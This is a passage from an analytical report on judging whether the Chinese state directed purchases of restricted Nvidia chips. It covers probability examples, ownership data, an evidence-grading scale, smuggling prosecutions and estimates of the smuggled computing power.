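Northlake's cooling patent is evidence of state direction only if companies that buy chips on government orders have such patents more often than companies that buy for themselves. The same test applies to a state shareholder, a founder's old job or an office shared with a state company, so an investigator needs to know how common each tie is in both groups.

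### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies have bought restricted chips, and government bodies directed 100 of those purchases. An investigator who knows nothing else about a buyer should assume a 10% chance that a government body directed the purchase.

Suppose also that 90% of the directed buyers have a state shareholder, and so do 40% of the others. That makes 90 directed buyers and 360 that acted on their own. Finding a state shareholder therefore raises the chance that a buyer was directed only to 20%, or 90 out of 450.

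The investigator then finds that the buyer holds a joint patent with a military university on the Entity List. If such patents are six times as common among directed buyers as among other buyers, the chance that this buyer was directed rises to 60%.

| What the investigator knows | Directed buyers | Other buyers | Chance of state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the company bought chips | 100 | 900 | 10% |
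| It has a state shareholder | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| It also has the patent, which is six times as common among directed buyers | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| It also has the patent, which is only twice as common among directed buyers | 27 | 54 | 33% |

The last row applies if the patent results from the shareholding. For example, the shareholder might be the university's investment company, which introduces companies it invests in to the university's laboratories. Many of those companies would then have a joint patent, whoever decided to buy the chips. An investigator who treats the two ties as independent would report 60% when the evidence supports 33%.

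The result also depends heavily on the starting chance, and there is no reliable estimate of that. The stronger patent evidence would raise a starting chance of 1% to 12%, and one of 30% to 85%.

### How common are state shareholders?

*Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) has the best figures. It uses the registration records of all 37.5 million Chinese firms active in 2019 and traces each firm through its holding companies to its ultimate owners. It counts a private owner as directly tied to the state if that owner and a state-owned firm each hold at least 10% of the same company, and as indirectly tied if its only connection to the state is through another private owner.

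The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts, except for the last row, which comes from SCCEI's *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, a Stanford summary of the research. The ranking is by registered capital, the money that owners commit to their companies.

| Rank among all owners | Private owners in the group | Direct state tie | Indirect state tie | No state tie |
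|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 519 | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 6,762 | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 84,503 | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Below 100,000 | More than 60 million | 6% for both kinds together | | 94% |

State ties are common among very large private owners but unusual among small ones. In the worked example, 40% of buyers the state had not directed had a state shareholder. If that figure were 64%, as it is for direct ties among the largest owners, finding a state shareholder would raise the chance that the state directed the buyer from 10% to 14%. If it were 6%, the chance would rise to 63%.

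But these rates are for owners, and one owner can have hundreds of companies. East Hope, a private aluminium and animal-feed group, counts as directly tied to the state, but state owners have stakes in only 14 of its 236 companies. The share of individual companies with a state shareholder is therefore lower than readers might infer from the table.

Nvidia's Chinese partners may be a closer comparison group for chip buyers. According to The Wire China, government bodies hold stakes of more than 10% in at least 17 partners, out of a directory of more than 120. That rate, about one in seven, would put the chance in the worked example at about 42%. The choice of comparison group can therefore affect the estimate more than the discovery does.

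Companies also have commercial reasons to want a state investor. In the late 1990s the young company Chery could not get a licence to make cars until it gave the state-owned Shanghai Automobile a 20% stake, which legally made Chery a subsidiary. Shanghai Automobile later sold the stake back. Bai and colleagues also found that private owners were growing quickly before they gained a state partner, so their success may partly explain the tie.

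The state partner typically holds about half of a joint venture, but its investment equals only about 30% of the private partner's capital across all its businesses. A private owner can therefore control its group while sharing control of the company that ordered the chips.

### Is ownership a good guide to control?

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more over private ones. State-owned companies pay it few dividends and often fail to carry out its decisions. It influences them mainly as a regulator, and it regulates private companies too. Large companies of both kinds receive subsidies, cultivate officials and carry out state policy.

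If they are right, the worked example gives a state shareholder too much weight. Suppose only half of directed buyers have one, because officials often give orders to companies the state does not own. Finding a state shareholder would then raise the chance that a buyer was directed from 10% to 12%. Finding none would lower it to about 8%, which would do almost nothing to clear the buyer.

Milhaupt and Zheng write about the state's relationship with large companies in general, not individual purchases, and they do not claim that ownership is irrelevant. They also describe influence running the other way, with companies winning favours by delivering what officials want. A company might buy chips that suit a government plan because it hopes for a subsidy, and from outside this would look much the same as a purchase the state had ordered.

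### What company records can add

A share register is the best starting point because it names owners and usually gives percentages. But China's registration records list only a company's immediate owners, so an investigator has to repeat the search at each level of ownership. The mainland records don't show who owns a foreign or Hong Kong company. Two of East Hope Aluminium's three immediate owners are Hong Kong holding companies, and Bai and colleagues had to work out from a bank's announcement who was probably behind them. Annual reports and shareholder agreements can confirm who votes the shares.

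Rithmax, an Nvidia partner whose legal name is Xiamen Yuanchou, is a good example of what the other records add. Local government funds in Xiamen own all of it. The register therefore connects it to the state but not to Inspur, the blacklisted server maker. The Wire China found four other links between the two:

- Rithmax registered an office in the Jinan complex where an Inspur subsidiary has listed an address.
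- Its registration papers give phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use.
- It markets four of its servers in the same words that Inspur uses.
- At least 22 inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary.

Each link has a possible innocent explanation. An office complex can have hundreds of tenants, and an agent who registers companies may put one phone number on many forms. Resellers copy their suppliers' descriptions. Big companies employ thousands of inventors, and some will share names with people elsewhere. But 22 matches are unlikely to all be coincidences, and together with the phone numbers they make a working relationship with Inspur likely. A lease for the same rooms, or payroll records for the same engineers, would confirm it. Neither company responded to the magazine.

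The four links could also have one cause. If Inspur moved a server team to Rithmax, the team might have brought its office, phones, sales text and engineers with it. The links would then be good evidence of that move, but not four separate pieces of evidence that Inspur controls Rithmax. None of them would show who ordered any chips.

Shared directors are usually better evidence than shared addresses because a director has legal powers in both companies. But some directors are nominees, who lend their names to many companies without running any of them. Signed contracts or board minutes can show whether a director actually makes decisions.

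### Patents and websites

Patents can show that companies have dealt with each other, as with Huawei and SiCarrier, but they are weak evidence of who controls a company and even weaker evidence of who ordered its hardware. A joint patent on server cooling, for example, may come from one student's project. A research contract or a shared budget would be evidence of a lasting partnership.

Changkuai, another Nvidia partner, applied for ten patents in about a year. All ten list the same three inventors, whose names also appear on patents from two blacklisted companies, the supercomputer maker Sugon and the server maker Nettrix. Several people could share any one of these names, especially since two of the three inventors have the surname Chen, one of the most common in China. But it is much less likely that two separate teams of inventors share all three names.

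Websites hosted in China need a registration number from the industry ministry, and the number on Changkuai's website belongs to Hygon, a blacklisted chip company whose largest shareholder is Sugon. A web designer might have copied the number by mistake, but the ministry's records list the sites registered under each number, so an investigator can check whether Hygon registered this one. If it did, Hygon took responsibility for the site, which is strong evidence of a relationship but does not show that Hygon owns Changkuai. None of the four companies responded to The Wire China.

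Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before it announces them. But companies can exaggerate in advertisements, and a recruiter may ask for experience with Nvidia's H100 only because good engineers have it. An advertisement is more convincing if it names a site and a cluster, and if employees' profiles or electricity contracts later confirm that the cluster exists.

### Careers, degrees and Party posts

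A past job does not show that a former employer can still give someone orders. Tens of millions of people work for the Chinese state and its companies, so almost any large company will have a manager who once did. A current second post, a continuing salary or a formal secondment would be much stronger evidence.

Degrees are even weaker evidence of state involvement. The Wire China gives figures for six of the Seven Sons universities, where between 13% and 26% of graduates who took jobs in 2019 went to Chinese defence contractors. Graduates of these universities are more likely to have defence careers than graduates of most others, but even at Northwestern Polytechnical, which had the highest share, about three in four of those who took jobs that year went elsewhere.

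Treating a degree as proof of state involvement can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A Beihang graduate told the magazine that the University of Illinois had revoked his federally funded PhD offer because of his tie to Beihang. He later earned a doctorate at another American university and now teaches in the United States. He said most of his classmates wanted good jobs. A manager's Chinese nationality doesn't help identify which Chinese buyers acted on state orders, because nearly all of them have Chinese managers.

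Party posts need the same care when used as evidence. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, roughly one person in fourteen, and its rules call for a branch in any workplace with three or more members. A private company with several hundred employees will almost certainly have enough members to form one. Many entrepreneurs also hold seats in legislatures or advisory bodies, which can be an honour, a channel for lobbying or both.

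A Party post is stronger evidence in a state-owned company, because the Party committee there discusses major decisions before the board takes them. The company's articles of association may say which decisions go to the committee. Minutes recording that the committee discussed a particular chip order would connect the Party to the purchase, but the Party secretary's title alone does not.

### Errors that make weak evidence look strong

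Many shareholding records are out of date by the time someone cites them. A state company owned 24% of East Hope Aluminium when the business began in 2003 but sold its stake in 2006, so anyone relying on an old copy of the register would still call the business state-invested. Even Bai and colleagues had to estimate ownership in 2000 and 2010 from records collected in 2013, because the history of changes was incomplete. Every stake cited therefore needs a date, which for a chip purchase should be the date of the order. The date changes the conclusion about the state shareholders in 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent.

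Investigators who search for English names can find false matches, because different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. They can also miss real matches, because one company can use several English names. Xiamen Yuanchou, for example, also goes by Rithmax, which is not a translation of its Chinese name. Investigators can avoid most mistakes about companies by using the 18-character code that China assigns to each company. People are harder to tell apart because most outsiders have only a name, although Bai and colleagues had encrypted identity numbers for individual owners.

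Long chains of ownership or acquaintance can connect almost anyone to the state. Some private owners in the 2019 data were up to forty steps away from a state owner, and more than 1.5 million were at least six steps away. Longer chains are also less certain. If each of five links is 80% likely to be real, the chance that all five are is about 33%. Even if every link is real, the state may have no influence over the private owner, because the owners at either end may never have heard of each other.

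Where investigators search also affects what they find. C4ADS reports that most of the institutions that bought the 56 restricted chips it identified have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It found these purchases in government procurement records, where most buyers are public bodies, so ties to the government were close to guaranteed. The finding helps identify buyers, but it cannot show what share of all restricted chips goes to state-linked buyers.

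An investigator who checks companies for many kinds of tie to the state will find some by chance. Suppose each of ten ties occurs independently in 5% of companies that the state has never directed. About 40% of those companies will have at least one. If the investigator reports only the tie they found, and not the nine they looked for without success, the result seems more remarkable than it is.

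### What foreigners can still look up

In 2023 users outside mainland China lost access to much of this material. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that they could no longer use the company-registry databases of Wind, Qichacha and Tianyancha, three Chinese data providers. A Wind salesperson told one user in Hong Kong that shareholding structures were off limits because of China's law on sending data abroad, according to ThePrint. The restrictions also affected patents and procurement documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by investingLive. The authorities also pressured foreign auditors and due diligence firms, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023).

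Some access later returned. Beijing approved an overseas version of Qichacha, starting with business users in Singapore and Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post reported. WireScreen and C4ADS published detailed findings in 2026, which shows that foreign researchers can still obtain a great deal of information.

The legal risk has grown, however. On 31 March 2026 China's cabinet issued Decree 834, a set of rules on supply chain security. Article 13 forbids collecting supply chain information in China in violation of Chinese law. Steptoe, an American law firm, reads the article as a cross-reference to existing laws, not a new ban on legitimate due diligence. But CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* warns that the article's scope is undefined and might cover routine questions to suppliers. Article 15 also allows Beijing to investigate a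 foreign company that cuts off normal trade with a Chinese customer, which an exporter might do because of what its checks found.

On 30 November, three US agencies warned that companies could face punishment under the decree for audits and due diligence, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" China's business environment.

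Because of these limits, an investigator abroad who finds no state shareholder may not be able to tell whether the company has none or the relevant page is closed to foreigners. Researchers who can't open the current register may use saved copies, which are more likely to list outdated shareholdings.

### Keeping the evidence and stating the conclusion

Because records can disappear, an investigator should save them in a form that others can check. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, written by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, gives a procedure. It is meant for investigations of war crimes and human rights abuses, but the method also works for company records:

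1. Save the page's web address, its underlying code and a dated image of the whole page.
2. Calculate a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Keep one untouched copy, work on another, and record everyone who handles them.
4. Trace each claim to its earliest available source, and ask what that source could know and what it stood to gain.

The fourth step would have prevented some of the double counting in press coverage of Aivres. OHCHR also warns that a false accusation can damage a person's or organisation's reputation, and this risk applies to any company named as a front for the state.

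The rules that American intelligence analysts follow are a useful model for stating conclusions. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, assigns a percentage range to each probability term. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. In the worked example, state direction is "likely" if the patent is independent evidence (60%) and "unlikely" if it follows from the shareholding (33%). Readers need to know which assumption the analyst made, and the standards require analysts to state assumptions on which a judgment depends.

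They also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might write that state direction is unlikely, then say in a new sentence that confidence is low because the share register is three years old. But a paper from the National Intelligence University says the standards did not define levels of confidence, so agencies have used them inconsistently. An outside investigator can avoid this problem by describing the gap in the evidence rather than only stating a confidence level.

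### A scale from "has a tie" to "was directed"

The scale below matches the wording of a claim to the evidence it needs.

| Grade | What an investigator can say | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company has a tie to the state | One dated record, with the identity of the person or company checked | Megaspeed, whose former parent reportedly had state shareholders |
| 2 | The company has a state shareholder | A current register that names the state body and its percentage at every level | Apulis Technology, an Nvidia partner in which government bodies hold 19.4% |
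| 3 | The state controls the company | A majority of votes, a controlling agreement or the company's own statement | Rithmax, which local government funds wholly own |
| 4 | The state probably directed the purchase | Evidence about this particular order, such as a matching budget or an insider's account, and a check of other explanations | The lithography project in Shenzhen, if Reuters' sources are right |
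| 5 | The state directed the purchase | An order, contract or tender from a government body for this hardware, or testimony that other records confirm | The Hubei earthquake bureau's purchase of servers |

More evidence of the same kind doesn't raise a company's grade. For example, having ten former officials on the staff is still only evidence of ties. Grade 4 requires evidence about the purchase itself. A company can reach grade 5 without passing through grades 2 and 3, since the state can direct companies it does not own.

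Maginfra, the licensed H200 buyer whose office appeared unused, is at grade 3 because a government-run asset manager in Jinan owns all of it. The Wire China reports that in November 2025 Maginfra agreed to supply 1.1 billion yuan ($162 million) of IT equipment to a listed arm of the China Development Bank, a state bank. The contract is evidence about a particular order, but the "IT equipment" may not include restricted chips, and the bank's subsidiary may have wanted it for ordinary business. To move Maginfra to grade 5, an investigator would need to find that the contract specifies restricted chips and that a government body directed the purchase.

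## Is the Chinese government directing these purchases?

For most of the restricted hardware that has reached China, no published order, budget or contract identifies who asked for it. Officials, analysts and prosecutors infer the motive from the pattern of the trade, and they reach different conclusions.

Some American politicians see the smuggling as a national effort. After prosecutors in Florida charged four people with smuggling Nvidia chips in November 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, said that China "will do whatever it must to catch up". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has warned that China is using smuggled American components to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and run surveillance, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are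 being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). In these remarks, neither Moolenaar nor the commission says that officials in Beijing place the orders, but both treat the trade as serving the state.

Others think public bodies buy chips for their own work. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that some smuggled chips may be reaching "research institutions or military end users", whose simulations usually need far fewer chips than training a leading AI model does.

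The simplest explanation is profit. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors unofficial chip markets, told Gerut that "the money is just too good." Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied chip smuggling, describes ordinary trading companies "opportunistically smuggling" once they notice what the chips sell for in China.

| | If Beijing directs the buying | If public bodies buy for themselves | If traders follow the price |
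|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | State bodies or their agents, with coordinated orders | Universities, bureaus and military units with separate budgets | Anyone who can pay |
| Prices | Matter less than getting the chips | Have to fit an ordinary budget | Leave a large margin for the seller |
| Secrecy | Inside China as well as abroad | Little inside China, except for military units | Mainly towards American suppliers and inspectors |
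| Beijing's behaviour | Lets in the chips it wants | Varies between agencies | Has no need to help, and may try to stop the trade |

More than one explanation can apply to the same chip purchase. A smuggler may care only about money, for example, while the customer is a public university that wants to run a simulation.

### Computing targets and official accusations

Chinese government plans set targets for computing. In October 2023 six central bodies, led by the industry ministry, called for national capacity of more than 300 billion billion operations a second by 2025. Such a target gives local officials a reason to support data centres and state companies a reason to build them. The target does not require Nvidia chips, and some plans favour Chinese ones. Shanghai's plan for 2024 and 2025, for example, called for more than half of the chips in new AI computing centres to be domestic.

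Local approvals are better evidence of official involvement. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, had approved 39 data centres whose developers planned to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. These approvals show that local officials accepted projects that depended on restricted hardware, but not that officials ordered the chips or that the developers obtained them. Former US officials told Bloomberg they believed there were only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China.

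American officials have also accused individual companies. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI developer, had evaded export controls to build its R1 model. Nvidia later said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, an unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek might have trained a newer model on Blackwell chips. Even if both accusations are true, they describe a private company getting chips it needed for its own business.

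The case for central direction is much stronger for chipmaking tools than for Nvidia chips. Reuters' sources said the government ran the lithography project in Shenzhen and set its deadline. No comparable account of a central programme to buy Nvidia chips has appeared.

### Beijing's rules on buying Nvidia chips

If Beijing were organising the purchase of Nvidia chips, its own policy since the summer of 2025 would be hard to explain:

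- In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
- In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
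- In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports. They started with Nvidia's models for China and went on to look for smuggled high-end chips.
- In November, Reuters reported new guidance that data-centre projects with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.
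- In January 2026, as Washington opened its licensing route for the H200, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country, according to Reuters.

Beijing relaxed this position slightly in July 2026. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to request approval, stating how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to use the H200s for training and prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

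ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That was a small part of what Washington had licensed each company to buy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports in early November.

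The approval system gives Beijing considerable control over which companies get chips, how many they get and for what purpose. But the companies decide whether to apply, and they pay for the chips, so an approval does not by itself show that the government ordered the purchase.

Beijing's restrictions are strong evidence that the central government has not directed H200 purchases since mid-2025, because officials who wanted those chips could have let in the licensed stock waiting in Hong Kong. The restrictions are weaker evidence about earlier purchases, which took place before Beijing began its public campaign against Nvidia's chips. They are also weaker evidence about Blackwell chips, which Washington still presumptively refuses to license. Beijing might turn away large numbers of H200s and still want a few thousand Blackwells.

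### Can a government want self-reliance and still tolerate smuggling?

The two policies are compatible. Limits on large-scale imports reserve most of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A few thousand smuggled chips take little of that market, and they give Chinese developers better hardware while domestic chips improve. Nvidia does not service smuggled systems, so their owners still have a reason to switch to a Chinese supplier.

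The Chinese government also rejects the American rules that smugglers break. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Gerut that China has "consistently opposed" what it considers the overstretching of national security and the abuse of export controls. The spokesperson said this violates the principles of fair competition and disrupts global supply chains. The spokesperson was objecting to the controls, not answering whether officials have ordered smuggled chips. But because China rejects the controls, its authorities have little reason to punish a buyer merely for breaking US law.

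Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government tolerates these purchases. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and traders there were quoting prices for complete servers. Northwestern Polytechnical University published its H200 award in October, which it probably would not have done if it expected the Chinese authorities to object.

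But smuggling may also continue because customs officers cannot find the chips. Officials can stop a licensed shipment by refusing the importer's application, but they have to find a smuggled one first. In a Texas case, investigators say smugglers put false labels on Nvidia hardware and declared it as "adapters". The port checks reported in October 2025 suggest at least part of the government wanted to stop this trade. Chinese figures for seizures and prosecutions would help show whether customs officers are ignoring smuggled chips or failing to find them.

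Different parts of the state may also want different things. An official responsible for industrial policy may want every data centre to use Huawei's chips, while an engineering department at a state university may want to finish its airflow simulation this year. The Wire China notes that Nvidia points to government tenders and guidelines from China's military leadership that promote domestic chips. These are good evidence of what the leadership prefers, but the purchases by universities and military units show that some public buyers still choose Nvidia.

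### How much a smuggler can earn

By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The shipments that C4ADS traced through Asia averaged about $268,000, or roughly one such server each. A trader who bought at that price and sold at the October quote would make more than $600,000 before paying for freight, intermediaries and lost shipments.

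The true margin may be smaller because the October figure was a quote, not a confirmed sale, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight cards at the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid that month would cost just over $500,000. That is still nearly twice the average value of the shipments C4ADS traced, and it excludes the rest of the server.

The price gap seems to be wider for Blackwell chips. One person told Reuters that sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, for a single server, roughly the price of a 72-chip rack outside China.

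Beijing has probably made smuggling more profitable. The American licences should have lowered the price of an H200 in China by creating a legal supply. Chinese officials kept most of that supply out while demand was rising, so buyers had to compete for the chips already in the country and those that smugglers could bring in.

A large profit margin explains why people risk smuggling chips, but it does not identify the customer, because a government buyer without a legal supplier would also have to pay the smuggler's price.

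Reuters reported in October that the Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Commercial demand is therefore large enough to support a smuggling trade without government direction.

### What prosecutors have alleged

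In the largest American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China. They allege that the scheme began around October 2023 and used a company in Southeast Asia as the apparent customer. Liaw is awaiting trial, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he denies the charges. Another defendant, a sales manager at Super Micro's office in Taiwan, remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

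The third man, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors called him a broker and "fixer" and said he had helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 to deceive a Commerce Department inspector, after the real servers had gone to China.

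At the average price of C4ADS's shipments, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,300 eight-chip servers, or 75,000 chips, far more than university departments could use. The customers were more likely companies that train large models or rent out computing power, which could include state telecom operators as well as private companies.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes him as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The new indictment goes further than the US government's November statement on Megaspeed, which left open whether anyone had committed a crime. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the allegation. Megaspeed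 has consistently denied wrongdoing.

The new charges also contain the closest link to the Chinese state in any of these cases. The US attorney, Jamie McDonald, said the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military" (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The Justice Department says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove this, they will show that a military supplier was an intermediary and that some customers had military ties. But a private military supplier can also trade chips for profit, so a contract or payment from a military unit for these servers would be much better evidence that the state directed the purchase.

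The profit motive is easier to see in the case of three men accused of inventing a Thai end user. In March 2024 one of them, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly drafted a pitch that described the business as "lucrative" and promised millions in profit on each order. He was looking for partners who could find customers for "AI, cloud, bit mining etc.", whereas someone filling a government order would already have a customer. His business partner allegedly told him to remove every reference to China because such references would attract the US government's attention.

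Prosecutors say the group had ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and that a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. A later attempt to buy 500 more also failed. When Gerut wrote about the case in May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges. One defendant's lawyer declined to comment, another defendant did not respond, and Gerut could not reach the third.

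The Texas case provides the most detail about the Chinese buyers. Alan Hao Hsu, a local businessman, pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export about 7,000 H100s and H200s worth $160 million. The Wire China identified one buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that appeared to be controlled by Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. In January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hsu's company. Two days later, Hsu's company paid the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips.

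That May, federal agents secretly removed chips from a warehouse in New Jersey, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. Someone connected to Fortune Global offered $1 million for their return. Employees of a data-centre company that serves Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance helped inspect the chips before the ransom was paid. This looks like a commercial operation, but the published payment trail stops at Fortune Global and does not show who would have used the chips. Two other defendants pleaded not guilty, and Shengda did not respond to the magazine.

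In the Florida case that prompted Moolenaar's remark, prosecutors allege that a fake property company helped send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Profit is a plausible motive there too, although a research institute could also use 400 chips.

Press accounts of these cases report no allegation that a Chinese government body ordered the hardware, and no charge of acting as an unregistered agent of China. This is only moderate evidence against state direction, because prosecutors do not need to prove who ordered the chips to win a smuggling case, and they may leave out facts that would expose intelligence sources. But they would have a reason to mention an order from a Chinese ministry if they could, since it would help them explain to a jury why the case mattered.

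### Which explanation fits which cases?

| Case | Best explanation on present evidence | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| University and earthquake bureau purchases | Public bodies buying for their own needs | A central budget or instruction covering several buyers |
| Data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai | Developers' plans, with local government support | Contracts showing that officials commissioned the chips |
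| H200s for large internet companies | Commercial demand, rationed by Beijing | An instruction to buy a set number |
| Thai end-user and Texas cases | Private profit | Proof that the final customer was a public body |
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | Profit for the sellers; the customers' motives are unclear | Payments or orders from a military or government body |
| Lithography project in Shenzhen | Central direction, if Reuters' sources are right | Evidence that Huawei ran it as a commercial project |

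The assessment of Super Micro and Megaspeed is the most likely to change. Neither the intelligence allegations about Alice Huang nor the new charges show who ordered the servers. If Liaw's case goes to trial, prosecutors may have to produce purchase orders, bank records and messages that identify the customers in China. Sun's guilty plea might also help identify them, since a broker who arranged the orders would probably know at least some of the people who placed them.

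## What does this mean for governing AI through control of computing power?

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by controlling and monitoring hardware. Governments attempting it do not know how many chips have reached China illegally or, in most cases, who wanted them. The customers' motives remain unclear in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted or missing computing power publicly alleged by the end of 2025. Some of these governments' newest measures do not depend on knowing who wanted the chips.

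### How much smuggled computing power does China have?

The newest full estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Newer chips count for more than one, so the number of physical chips is lower, at about 466,000.

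Epoch made this estimate in two ways and combined the results. For the first, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and increased it for smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version using middle values goes like this:

1. Count three-quarters of the chips alleged in the Super Micro case, half of those missing at Megaspeed and all the others. This gives about 191,000.
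2. Multiply by 0.8, Epoch's middle estimate of how accurate the allegations are. This leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by 0.25, on the assumption that the allegations cover only a quarter of the trade. This gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method. The last step would give about 190,000 if the allegations covered 80% of the trade, and 1.5 million if they covered 10%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch based its rate partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

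In the second method, Epoch multiplied the likely number of chip dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. The two methods' results are reassuringly close, but both rely on press reports and probably include some of the same chips.

Epoch adapted the dealer method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. These three estimates are best read as versions of one model, not as independent measurements.

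Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing power. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic factories, so the smuggled share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.8 million, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch's median is about a quarter of that. Even with the smuggled chips, China's share of the world's AI computing power would be modest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% without them, and the median would add about 3 percentage points.

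Customs statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through Hong Kong, so the gap is a good reason to investigate but not a reliable measure of how much was smuggled.

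### From dollars to chips

Much of the public evidence gives values in dollars. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the conversion is simple:

| Hardware | Reported value | Approximate chips | What the records establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and the mainland | $13.4 million | 360 | Chips left a third country for Hong Kong or the mainland |
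| Megaspeed's imports | $4.6 billion | 123,000 | Chips arrived in Southeast Asia |

The assumed price is slightly high. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips averaged about $34,000 each, or $270,000 for a server of eight. The university purchases in C4ADS (2026) average $30,000 a chip, though many were older models at Chinese prices. At $270,000 per server, the traced shipments would hold about 400 chips. Whatever the price, Megaspeed's total is more than 340 times the traced total, and the import records don't show that any of Megaspeed's chips moved on to China.

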